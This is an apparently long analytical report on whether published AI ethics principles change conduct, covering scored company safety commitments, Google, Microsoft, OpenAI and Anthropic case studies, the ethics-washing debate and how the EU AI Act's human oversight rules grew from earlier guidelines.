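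This estimate assumes that both groups would have changed at the same rate without the document. The assumption would fail if the foundation adopted the document because its members were already becoming keener on disclosure. Researchers could check whether the two groups were changing at the same rate in the months before adoption. They could also count how often the files include an instruction that the document doesn't mention, such as keeping passwords out of code. If that instruction spread just as much, the projects were probably improving their files generally. Better still, the foundation could introduce the document to randomly chosen projects first.

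Coding agents came to rely on configuration files only in the past few years, so there are no files from before Australia published its principles in 2019 to compare with later ones. Researchers would have to study a newer principles document, or an older type of file such as a project's guidelines for contributors. For agents, they could measure conduct as well as text. Voria and colleagues have already matched each version of a configuration file to the code that agents wrote while it was in force, so a similar study could check whether agents began to disclose their work after a developer told them to.

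## Company conduct checked against published principles

A principles document is usually a promise by a whole organisation, so researchers and journalists can check it against the organisation's later conduct as well as against engineering files, which record what one team asked of its software. Often nobody else will check, because very few documents make anyone responsible for punishing breaches.

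### Documents with an enforcement mechanism

AlgorithmWatch sorted the documents in its inventory by whether the issuer can enforce them. A "binding agreement" comes from an organisation that can sanction those who ignore it. This category includes government instruments, certificates that the issuer can revoke, and the principles of a company whose ethics board or ombudsperson can at least question its decisions. A "voluntary commitment" contains clear rules that an organisation agrees to follow, with no stated consequence for breaking them. In a "recommendation", the issuer tells others what to do or asks for measures that it could not carry out itself.

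*In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) found practical enforcement mechanisms in only ten of the more than 160 documents in AlgorithmWatch's inventory, or about 6%. That count is lenient, since a board that can question a decision may have no power to reverse it. The archived inventory labels eight documents as binding agreements, four of them from the private sector. One of those four is Google's external advisory council on AI, which Google had shut down a year before the paper came out. The inventory lists Google's 2018 principles as a voluntary commitment.

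Breaking an unenforceable promise can still have consequences for a company. When AlgorithmWatch launched the inventory, it argued that employees, advocacy groups and academics could try to hold issuers to their published promises, although it put the burden of proof on the issuers. A year later, Haas and Gießler were more pessimistic and asked whether guidelines that nobody can apply or enforce might do more harm than having none. The answer depends partly on whether anyone checks companies' conduct against their promises, and on what happens when they find a breach.

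### Scoring the White House commitments

Seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments include testing models for dangers before release and preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 signatories. Two of the researchers separately scored each company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83%), and Apple lowest, with 4 (13%). The average was 53%.

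One of the commitments was to reward outsiders who report weaknesses in a company's AI systems. A company could set up a new reward scheme, known as a bug bounty, or extend an existing one to its AI systems. Wang and colleagues scored each option as a separate indicator. Adobe got the point for extending a scheme because it had announced that its existing bounty now covered Firefly, its image generator. Salesforce had also cited its bug bounty as proof that it was keeping the promise, but it got no point because it did not specify that the bounty covered its own AI systems. Each indicator is worth a thirtieth of the total, so this decision lowered Salesforce's score by 3.3 percentage points.

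Salesforce may well accept reports about its AI. If it does, it could have earned the point by adding a sentence to its website, without changing anything its engineers do. Scores like these mostly measure disclosure. Companies promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so a zero on the others is not evidence of a broken promise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but think companies that make public promises should also show publicly how they keep them. That is reasonable for bug bounties, which work better if people know about them, but less so for the security of model weights, where a full public account could help a thief.

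Some points reflect neither conduct nor disclosure, because the team gave a company full marks on any promise that did not apply to it. Anthropic made no models that generate images or sound, so it received all four points for watermarking such content. Palantir received the same four, and three more for securing model weights, because as far as the researchers knew it did not develop frontier models. Those seven points were half of Palantir's total of 14. On the 23 indicators that did apply, it would have scored 30% instead of 47%.

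These default marks also seem to explain why the paper gives the average score for weight security as 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the results. The average is 22.9% if Palantir gets full marks and 16.7% if it gets zeros.

The two scorers at first gave the same mark in 363 of the 480 cases (76%), which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement, and they settled the rest by discussion. But if both awarded points about as often as the final results do, they would have agreed half the time by chance. Correcting for this gives a kappa of about 0.51, which is only moderate agreement. Much of the disagreement arose because the promises were vague, such as "protecting children". Meta got that point for working with two child protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

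It is harder still to tell whether the promises changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Companies earned points on two indicators about sharing information just for being members, which accounts for up to 7 points of the 34-point gap. The rest may reflect better practice, or only that big AI developers publish more reports. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but Wang and colleagues point out that the market rewards them for that anyway.

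### The Seoul promises

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are easier to check. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that other organisations signed later.

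Just after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group, reported that most of the 16, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept their promises. Some were only late. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows that twelve signatories, including Meta and xAI, have published a framework and six have not. Of the other two, IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. So 12 of 20 signatories (60%) have clearly kept this part of the promise.

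*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Commitments worded with "may" got lower marks than those worded with "will", and most companies had kept their discretion over when to pause. A company that copied the best provision from its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low marks aren't only the result of criteria that no AI company could meet.

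These scores measure what companies promise rather than what they do, so a company that writes a detailed framework and ignores it will outscore one with careful staff and a short framework. The team also discloses a conflict of interest, as its organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The ranking also depends on the evidence used. Meta finished ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, but another project, AI Lab Watch, which also looks at practice outside the frameworks, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

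Stelling and colleagues do report some conduct. xAI's framework included a commitment to share evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card. Grok 4 also exceeded the cyber capability thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final framework, published the month after the model's release, had no such thresholds. In February 2025 xAI had committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give them access to material. Google DeepMind made similar changes. It had defined a dangerous level of AI research ability partly by a doubling of the pace of progress, but it removed the number in the next version of its framework.

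If a company rewrites a commitment and then does something only the earlier version ruled out, it has not technically broken the commitment. A proper check has to compare versions, because the current text alone won't show the change.

California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and provides for fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework. Nearly all the documents in AlgorithmWatch's inventory lacked such an enforcement mechanism. The fines also give lawyers a reason to prefer "may" to "will" when wording these frameworks. According to Stelling and colleagues, it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

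### The 2026 index

For the Future of Life Institute's broader *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very capable systems, was a D+, according to the institute's summary.

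The letter grades look more decisive than the scores behind them. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports an average of 2.66 for Anthropic, just below the 2.7 needed for a B-, and 2.28 for OpenAI, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The experts also chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far they disagreed.

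These grades also depend heavily on what companies disclose. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), they are based largely on published material, supplemented by a questionnaire that five of the nine companies completed. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not reply, and the three companies that failed are all among them. Those three may be less safe, or they may only have disclosed less. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers who release their models' weights and leave customers to add safety controls. The institute is also an advocate, having long campaigned for stronger action against catastrophic AI risks, and several of the experts share its concerns.

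The index is most useful for checking whether companies have kept earlier promises, which an outsider can do by comparing texts. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came close to specified dangers. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. A reversal is easier to judge when the company explains it. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic published a long explanation when it removed its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done for their changes.

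### Google and the weapons clause

Scores combine many promises, most of which are easy to keep. Whether a company keeps a promise is more informative when keeping it means losing money, customers or time.

The best-known example is Google's 2018 AI principles, which ruled out weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google withdrew from Project Maven before it published them, so that decision does not test whether it follows them. A better test came in October 2018, when Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but also that it lacked government certifications required for parts of the contract, so the principles may not have been decisive. Two months later, Google announced that it would not sell general-purpose facial recognition until it had worked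 through the policy questions. Amazon was already selling facial recognition to the police at the time.

The exclusions in Google's AI principles did not rule out all military work, so the company could take a share of a Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022 without violating them. Some employees thought that Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, did violate the principles. Google replied that the contract was not aimed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Outsiders could not settle the dispute without knowing how the Israeli government used the cloud services.

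On 4 February 2025 Google removed the exclusions from its AI principles. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, compared the new page with screenshots of the old one and found that the passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue" was gone. The American privacy group EPIC said in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that Google had replaced it with vaguer language that would allow work on weapons and surveillance. Google still promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

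James Manyika, a senior executive, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave the company's reasons in a blog post. Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) quotes their references to global competition for AI leadership and an "increasingly complex geopolitical landscape". They argued that democracies should lead AI development. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) points out that the change came a few weeks after Google's chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration. Google also faced commercial pressure. *Google revises AI principles lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications* notes that the pledge had set Google apart from Amazon and Microsoft. By 2025, several AI developers were selling to the military.

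The exclusions lasted six years and eight months. During that time, Google gave up at least some business, citing the principles. It dropped the exclusions when what it wanted to sell changed.

### Google's ethics council

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to discuss hard questions raised by its AI principles, such as facial recognition. The members included Luciano Floridi of AI4People and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti withdrew from the council.

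Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met. The company said the council could not work as intended in the current environment and that it would look for other ways to get outside opinions. Closing the council did not break the principles Google published in 2018, which did not promise outside scrutiny. The council could only have given advice, but without it Google alone decided what words in the principles such as "appropriate" meant.

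There is little evidence that Google dissolved the council to escape oversight. The pressure came from staff who wanted a different council, and Google could have kept the existing one by ignoring them. Still, the case shows that an outside body provides little oversight if the company that created it can quickly dissolve it.

### Microsoft and emotion recognition

In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw features of its Azure Face service that estimated a person's emotional state and attributes such as gender and age from a photograph. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using the features.

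Microsoft announced that it would withdraw its emotion-recognition technology when it released a new version of its Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook that turns the company's six general principles, such as fairness and privacy, into requirements for product teams. Natasha Crampton, who was in charge of responsible AI at Microsoft, said the company made the decision because scientists did not agree on what emotions are, software could not reliably infer them across regions and groups of people, and the practice raised privacy concerns. Microsoft kept the technology for some uses, such as an app that describes the world to blind people.

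This is the clearest case here of a company acting on general values. Staff turned the values into rules and checked a product against them, and the company removed features that failed.

The cost was probably small, though. Microsoft did not publish what it earned from emotion recognition, but the features were a minor part of a large cloud business. The science behind them had attracted criticism for years, and in 2021 the European Commission had proposed rules on emotion recognition as part of what became the AI Act. Microsoft might have made the same decision for legal or commercial reasons even if it had had no published principles.

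### OpenAI and Anthropic on military use

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy, which tells customers what they may not do with its models, banned both weapons development and "military and warfare" uses. On 10 January, OpenAI replaced its list of banned uses with broader instructions, including one not to use its services to harm people. It kept the ban on developing or using weapons but dropped the ban on military uses. The Intercept reported the deletion two days later.

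OpenAI said it had wanted a clearer policy and that some national security work fitted its mission. It gave the example of a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure widely used software. The example is sensible, since the old wording could have ruled out harmless work. OpenAI's later work went further. It announced a partnership with the arms company Anduril on defences against drones in December 2024, and won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025.

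A company can enforce a usage policy only against its customers, by cutting off those who violate it. Nobody could stop OpenAI from rewriting its policy when it wanted a customer that the old wording excluded.

Anthropic also relaxed its policy in June 2024, when it published exceptions that let selected government agencies use its model Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. It kept other restrictions, such as the one on designing or using weapons. In July 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the Department of Defense demanded that its AI suppliers accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic agreed to most of this but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

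The department said it had no plans for either, but that a supplier could not decide how the military lawfully used a product. It threatened to cancel the contract and to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that could also drive away other defence contractors. On 26 February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He argued that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that the law had not yet adapted to AI's ability to assemble scattered data into a picture of anyone's life.

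The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced the supply-chain designation. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

Within hours of the order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified networks. It said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, although the contract allowed all lawful purposes. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording on the surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's stand had probably made it harder for a competitor to sign without addressing these limits.

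Anthropic's refusal is the strongest case of a company accepting a serious loss to keep a published limit. But the limits it defended were narrower than its general policy. Amodei said that partly autonomous weapons were vital to defence. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Such a strike would violate neither limit if a person had approved it.

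The refusal came in the same month that Anthropic gave up its unilateral promise to pause. By refusing the Pentagon, the company risked losing the business of one customer and its contractors, whereas a pause might have let competitors overtake it. That may be why it kept its limits on use but not its promise to pause, although Amodei may also have thought the limits more important.

### Comparing the cases

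| Case | What the company had published | Cost of keeping to it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, weapons and surveillance | A list of applications it would not pursue | Defence contracts, which grew more attractive over time | Cited the principles in 2018; deleted the list in 2025 |
| Google, ethics council | A plan for outside advice | A dispute with its own staff | Closed the council after nine days |
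| Microsoft, emotion recognition | General values and an internal standard | Sales of a minor feature | Withdrew the feature |
| OpenAI, military use | A ban addressed to customers | National security work | Deleted the ban and kept the one on weapons |
| Anthropic, limits on use | Restrictions in its usage policy | A contract worth up to $200 million, and perhaps other customers | Refused to drop two limits |

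Specific prohibitions seem to have constrained companies more than general values did, at least for a time, probably because breaches of them are easier to spot. Microsoft's withdrawal is only a partial exception, since the company applied its general values through detailed internal rules.

Specific prohibitions were also the principles that companies deleted. Google removed its exclusions, OpenAI removed its military ban, and several developers removed their promises to pause. Nobody needed to delete a commitment to fairness or accountability, because such general values rarely force a company to turn down a sale. The survival of a principle is therefore a poor sign that it works. Google's 2018 exclusions were narrow enough for it to do a good deal of military business before it deleted them. The Future of Life Institute therefore overstates what Google had promised when it describes the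 change from 2024 to 2026 as a reversal by companies that had banned military applications.

Publishing a commitment seems to expose a company to more criticism when it changes course. Google had to retract its pledge in front of reporters who had kept copies, and it received a wave of criticism that Amazon and Microsoft, which had made no such pledge, had no reason to expect. But Google was willing to accept the bad publicity, and no court, regulator or customer punished it for changing its mind. OpenAI drew less criticism, perhaps because it changed one line in a long policy and could point to a harmless use that the old line had blocked.

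In Anthropic's case, the effect of the published text is hard to separate from that of the contract. The department had agreed to Anthropic's restrictions when it signed, so it needed the company's consent to change them. Unlike a principles document, a contract is enforceable. Anthropic's leaders had also publicly staked their reputations on the two limits, and many of its employees and customers had presumably chosen the company partly for its stance on safety. A company with the same text but different owners, staff and customers might have given in.

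### What well-known cases leave out

These five cases are a poor sample because they are well known only for the dramatic events they involved. Suppose companies keep 80 of 100 promises that come under pressure and break the other 20. If journalists report 5% of the kept promises and 60% of the broken ones, the public hears of 4 kept and 12 broken. Broken promises then make up three-quarters of the known cases, although companies broke only one in five.

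The bias can also run the other way. If a company quietly violates a vague principle, or a secret contract allows something that its published policy forbids, there may be no story. Journalists also won't hear about a surveillance product that an engineer never proposed because she knew the principles excluded it. Staff who raise concerns internally could report some of these decisions, but the interviews with practitioners showed that many are not free to talk.

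Selection bias especially affects the comparison between prohibitions and general values. It is much easier to report that a company has dropped a ban on weapons than that it has become less "socially beneficial". Most known cases of companies keeping or abandoning their principles will therefore involve specific promises, even if general values influence just as many decisions. All five cases here also come from large American companies, and three concern military work, where the customer is powerful and public interest is high. They are weak evidence of how a small firm handles bias in its hiring software.

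A fairer test would start with the promises instead of news coverage. Researchers could take every company document that AlgorithmWatch classed as a voluntary commitment in 2020, list the specific promises in each, and find out what happened to each promise. Wang and colleagues chose their cases this way, scoring every signatory on every commitment, but they relied on what companies chose to publish. To measure conduct, researchers would also need contracts, product records and customer interviews. They would also have to record separately the promises that no company had yet had reason to break.

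## Ethics washing or a first step toward law

Companies have dropped published promises when keeping them became expensive. Many critics go further and argue that companies publish AI principles to discourage regulation. Defenders see them as preparation for law. The two views are easier to test now than in 2019, because several governments have since passed laws on AI.

### What counts as ethics washing

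To prove ethics washing, a critic has to show that an organization made a public commitment, that it did so to gain trust or avoid regulation, and that it did not change its conduct to match.

Ben Green's introduction to the journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021) defines ethics washing much as above, but some critics use the term more loosely. According to Times Higher Education, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger described it as an attempt to "organise and cultivate ethical debates" in order to delay or avoid regulation. Under this definition, a company that kept every promise would still be ethics washing if it used its good record to argue against a law.

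*Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* (Floridi, 2019) distinguishes "ethics bluewashing" from "ethics lobbying". Ethics bluewashing means making misleading claims, or taking superficial measures, to look more ethical than one is. Ethics lobbying means exploiting ethics to delay, weaken or avoid "good and necessary legislation". Evidence of one is not evidence of the other, and a critic who alleges ethics lobbying also has to show that the law was a good one.

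Sincere principles that fail can look much like ethics washing. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, describes a member of DeepMind's ethics team who repeatedly told a conference that the company acted ethically. DeepMind had received health data on 1.6 million people without a legal basis, for which she blamed the British government. Her defence had some basis, since Britain's data protection regulator had ruled in 2017 that the hospital trust that supplied the data broke the law. DeepMind had also appointed independent reviewers for its health work, and they published criticisms of it. But the panel ended after Google took over the health division in 2018. The people who set it up may well have been sincere, even if those who later let it end cared less about outside scrutiny.

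A company can also honour its principles in part. Suppose a firm that sells hiring software promises that its systems will avoid unfair bias. It tests its best-known product every year and fixes the faults, but never tests five cheaper ones. The tests help applicants, so the promise has some effect. The firm is ethics washing if it uses those tests to reassure buyers of the other five products. If it says clearly which product it tested, it is still doing less than it should, but it isn't ethics washing.

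*AI-washing* (2025) applies its title term to companies that deceptively overstate or understate their use of AI, which differs from ethics washing. In 2023, for example, Coca-Cola announced that AI had helped to create a new drink, without explaining how. The announcement contained no ethical promise. Understating the use of AI can also be ethics washing. If an insurer tells customers that a person reviews every claim, but its staff approve the software's refusals unread, it has both understated its use of AI and made a false promise of human oversight. False statements of fact are easier to punish than failures to follow stated values. In March 2024, two American investment advisers agreed to pay $400,000 in penalties for false claims about their use of AI.

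### The charge in four premises

As a claim about the whole industry, the charge of ethics washing runs like this:

1. Companies publish principles when regulation threatens.
2. The texts are too vague for anyone to show a breach.
3. Conduct does not change.
4. Regulation comes later than it otherwise would, because of the principles.

Wagner's main concern was the last premise. He argued that governments unable or unwilling to regulate had adopted ethics as the "easy" option. When the European Commission planned to base its AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, for instance, Wagner asked why it did not simply enforce the Charter. He thought that turning rights into guidelines made them "potential" rights, which nobody could claim in court and which would become binding only if companies violated them often and publicly enough. A company that wanted binding rules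 would then have a reason to break the guidelines.

Wagner also proposed six minimum conditions for taking an ethical commitment seriously:

- The organisation involves the people affected early and regularly.
- Someone independent oversees it.
- It explains how it reaches decisions.
- It can justify its choice of values, and the list is stable.
- Its ethics do not replace fundamental rights.
- It states how its commitments relate to existing law, and what happens when they conflict.

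These conditions are useful because an outsider can check most of them without knowing anyone's motives.

Metzinger, who made the charge of ethics washing, was one of the 52 experts who wrote the EU's 2019 guidelines. In an article published the week they came out, he called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He also called them the best in the world on the subject, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. Both judgements can be true if other guidelines were worse.

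Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, makes the broadest attack on AI principles. He calls them meaningless because their key terms are contested, isolated because the industry and university courses largely ignore ethics, and toothless because breaking them has no consequences. He also calls them dangerous because they use up money and effort that could go to better methods such as auditing. He cites the lawyer Paul Nemitz, who regarded the focus on ethics as a clever move by companies to delay regulation. Munn also mentions Uber and Airbnb, which expanded faster than lawmakers could respond. Neither company needed AI principles to do that, which suggests that technology companies can grow faster than the law adapts without them.

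Each premise needs different evidence.

| Premise | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would undercut it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish when regulation threatens | Internal memos that give regulation as the reason; release dates that follow announcements of new laws | Release dates that follow staff protests or rivals' documents |
| The texts are too vague to breach | Careful readers who cannot agree whether an act complies | An act that nearly everyone agrees would break the promise |
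| Conduct does not change | No difference from similar firms that published nothing | Products changed, or sales refused, because of the text |
| Regulation is delayed as a result | Lawmakers who postpone a bill because principles exist | Laws drawn from the principles; equal delays where nobody published any |

### Replies to the critics

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts much of the criticism of companies but objects to critics who dismiss ethics itself. In the longer version in *Technology Ethics in Action*, she rejects a sharp division between ethics and law, because people who write and interpret laws constantly make moral judgements. A critic who demands "law, not ethics" still needs moral reasons for choosing which law. Bietti also objects to treating ethics as mere corporate politics or as separate from justice. Her argument defends moral philosophy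 against the charge of ethics washing, but she concludes that companies' ethics programmes are by and large wrong.

Defenders of guidelines answer Munn more directly, arguing that a legislature, a regulator or a certification scheme can enforce a text that cannot enforce itself. Some guidelines also contain dozens of detailed requirements, including the audits and consultation that Munn wants. This is a good answer to the claim that principles are useless by nature, but it does not show that companies want anyone to enforce them.

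Floridi sees a permanent role for self-regulation alongside law. In his examples, a company might refuse to fully automate a medical procedure even where that is legal, or pay gig workers better than the law requires. These are reasonable, but they support self-regulation only if the company goes beyond the law instead of offering its principles as a substitute for legislation.

### Motives, wording and conduct

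Some evidence supports the premise about timing. The number of new documents peaked in 2018, the year the EU's data protection regulation took effect and the Commission announced its plan for AI guidelines. But Google published its principles after a staff revolt, and Floridi thinks some organisations wrote theirs because they feared seeming left behind. Governments published about as many documents as companies did.

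The evidence shows more clearly how companies used their principles than why they wrote them. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer, reports that many organisations with principles argued strongly for self-regulation, often using their own guidance as an argument against binding law. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) cites a 2019 paper in which Google still favoured self-regulation and co-regulation, but in January 2020 Google's chief executive wrote that AI needed to be regulated. For *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics* (2020), Taylor and Dencik interviewed activists, scholars and people in industry, and found that firms vary considerably in how they use ethics.

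The premises about vagueness and conduct are hard to reconcile, because if a promise is too vague to breach, nobody can show that a company's conduct fails to match it. A critic of a vague promise has to argue instead that it misleads people into thinking it means more than it does. But some promises, such as Google's exclusion of weapons, were specific enough to breach.

The premise that "conduct does not change" is too strong as a general claim, since Microsoft withdrew a product under its internal standard and Anthropic refused a customer's demand. Munn relies partly on McNamara's null result, but that experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. The premise is more plausible if it covers only general values that no internal rule or reviewer backs.

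### How few documents proposed binding rules

*On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) reports that 98% of the 200 documents in the corpus (196) proposed soft law and 4.5% (nine) proposed binding rules. A document could count in both categories, and at least five did.

Governments issued about 48 of the 200 documents, and 18.7% of those, or nine, proposed binding rules. So apparently every proposal for binding rules came from a government, but about four out of five government documents contained none.

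These figures fit the suspicion that principles took the place of law, but are weak evidence for it. The team searched for guidelines and principles, so it was bound to find mostly soft law. Most of the documents also date from before 2020, when governments were just starting to consider the subject. Finding out whether the principles delayed regulation requires looking at what those governments did next.

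### The EU's missing red lines

The EU is a useful case because the Commission ordered ethics guidelines and then proposed a law. For *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta interviewed members of the expert group that wrote the guidelines. Of the group's 52 members, 26 came from industry, including 23 from companies such as Google, Airbus and IBM and three from lobby associations. Four were experts in ethics, and ten were organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights.

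The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops they proposed four. Industry members then pressed the group to remove the term. The final text contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" and describes the same uses as "concerns". Ursula Pachl, of the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby association Digitaleurope, had made sure of this. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Taylor and Dencik give a similar account of corporate members' objections, though both accounts may rest on the same people's memories.

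Academics as well as industry pushed for cuts. Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group unless it removed a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems becoming independent of people. One of the people who helped to draft the red lines, Bergmann, worked for a company.

Work on the guidelines delayed work on law, at least briefly. The group was also supposed to recommend regulation, but in November 2018 it suspended that discussion because it feared finishing the guidelines late. This is the most direct evidence for the last premise. But the group still published its recommendations in June 2019, as the Commission had asked, and they included a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals, which restored one of the red lines missing from the guidelines within three months.

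In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, about to become the Commission's president, promised legislation on AI within her first 100 days. The Commission produced only a discussion paper in February 2020, and many members of the expert group were disappointed, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, about 13 months after the promised date. The pandemic and the size of the task could explain that delay just as well as any debate on ethics could. The Act then took three years and three months to enter into force, a year less than the EU's data protection regulation.

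The Act deals with three of the four proposed red lines, and turns two of them into prohibitions, at least in part.

| Proposed red line | Treatment in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Research on autonomous weapons | None: the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes |
| Scoring citizens | Article 5 bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment |
| Identifying people automatically by their faces | Article 5 bans live identification by police in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack |
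| AI that hides what it is | Article 50 requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |

The Commission proposed banning social scoring only by public authorities, but negotiators extended the ban to companies. As Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, an EU regulation binds private companies directly, without further national legislation. The bans have applied since February 2025, almost six years after the experts removed the red lines from their guidelines.

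### From human oversight to Article 14

Human oversight is the easiest principle to trace from the guidelines into the AI Act. In 2019 the experts put it in the first of their seven requirements and described three forms: a person can intervene in every decision, monitor the system as it runs, or stay in command of its overall activity, including its wider effects on society. They also recommended more testing and stricter governance for systems that allowed less human oversight.

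Article 14 of the Act turns this into a duty on companies that build high-risk systems. It adds a list of what the people in charge must be able to do:

- understand the system's abilities and limits
- stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore or reverse that output
- stop the system

When a system identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Companies that breach the Act's requirements for high-risk systems face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

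Lawmakers also narrowed the principle. The guidelines were for AI in general, but Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, and national or EU law can exempt police and border authorities from the two-person rule. Under the same requirement, the guidelines had called for a fundamental rights assessment before the development of any system that might endanger those rights. The Act moves this duty to Article 27 and imposes it mainly on public bodies, providers of public services, lenders and some insurers. Article 14 omits the guidelines' idea of overseeing a system's wider social and economic effects, and their rule that less oversight calls for more testing.

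A lender's software for scoring loan applicants usually counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Article 14 requires that a loan officer be able to overrule the score, but it doesn't require her to do so, and if her manager rewards speed, she may accept every refusal the software recommends. The principle of human oversight is now far more specific, and a regulator can enforce it, but its effect still depends on how the lender has its staff review the scores.

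The Commission stated in its 2021 proposal for the Act that it had derived the requirements from the expert group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tested. The Act's introductory recitals also list the group's seven principles. The guidelines clearly gave lawmakers much of their material, but lawmakers might have required human oversight without them, since the 2016 data protection regulation already gave people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions.

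### Definitions, a treaty and China's review rules

The OECD's clearest influence on law is its definition of AI. The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI partly by a list of programming techniques, but the final Act closely follows the OECD's 2023 definition, which describes an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Council of Europe's AI convention uses almost the same words, and a 2020 American law borrowed from the OECD's earlier definition. A shared definition helps settle which systems a law covers, though it does not determine what their makers have to do.

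The Council of Europe opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. According to Golpayegani and colleagues, the EU and 18 countries had signed it by March 2026, but none had ratified it, so it was not yet binding. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members. Even then, each party can choose whether to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or deal with those companies in some other way.

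In China, binding rules soon followed ethical norms. A government expert committee issued ethical norms for AI in September 2021, and binding rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. Trial measures in force since December 2023 require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics review committees if their work in fields such as AI touches on sensitive ethical questions. Outside experts must also review some projects, including algorithms that can sway public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems that affect safety or health. In August 2025 the industry ministry published draft review rules specifically for AI. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to improving ethical norms for AI.

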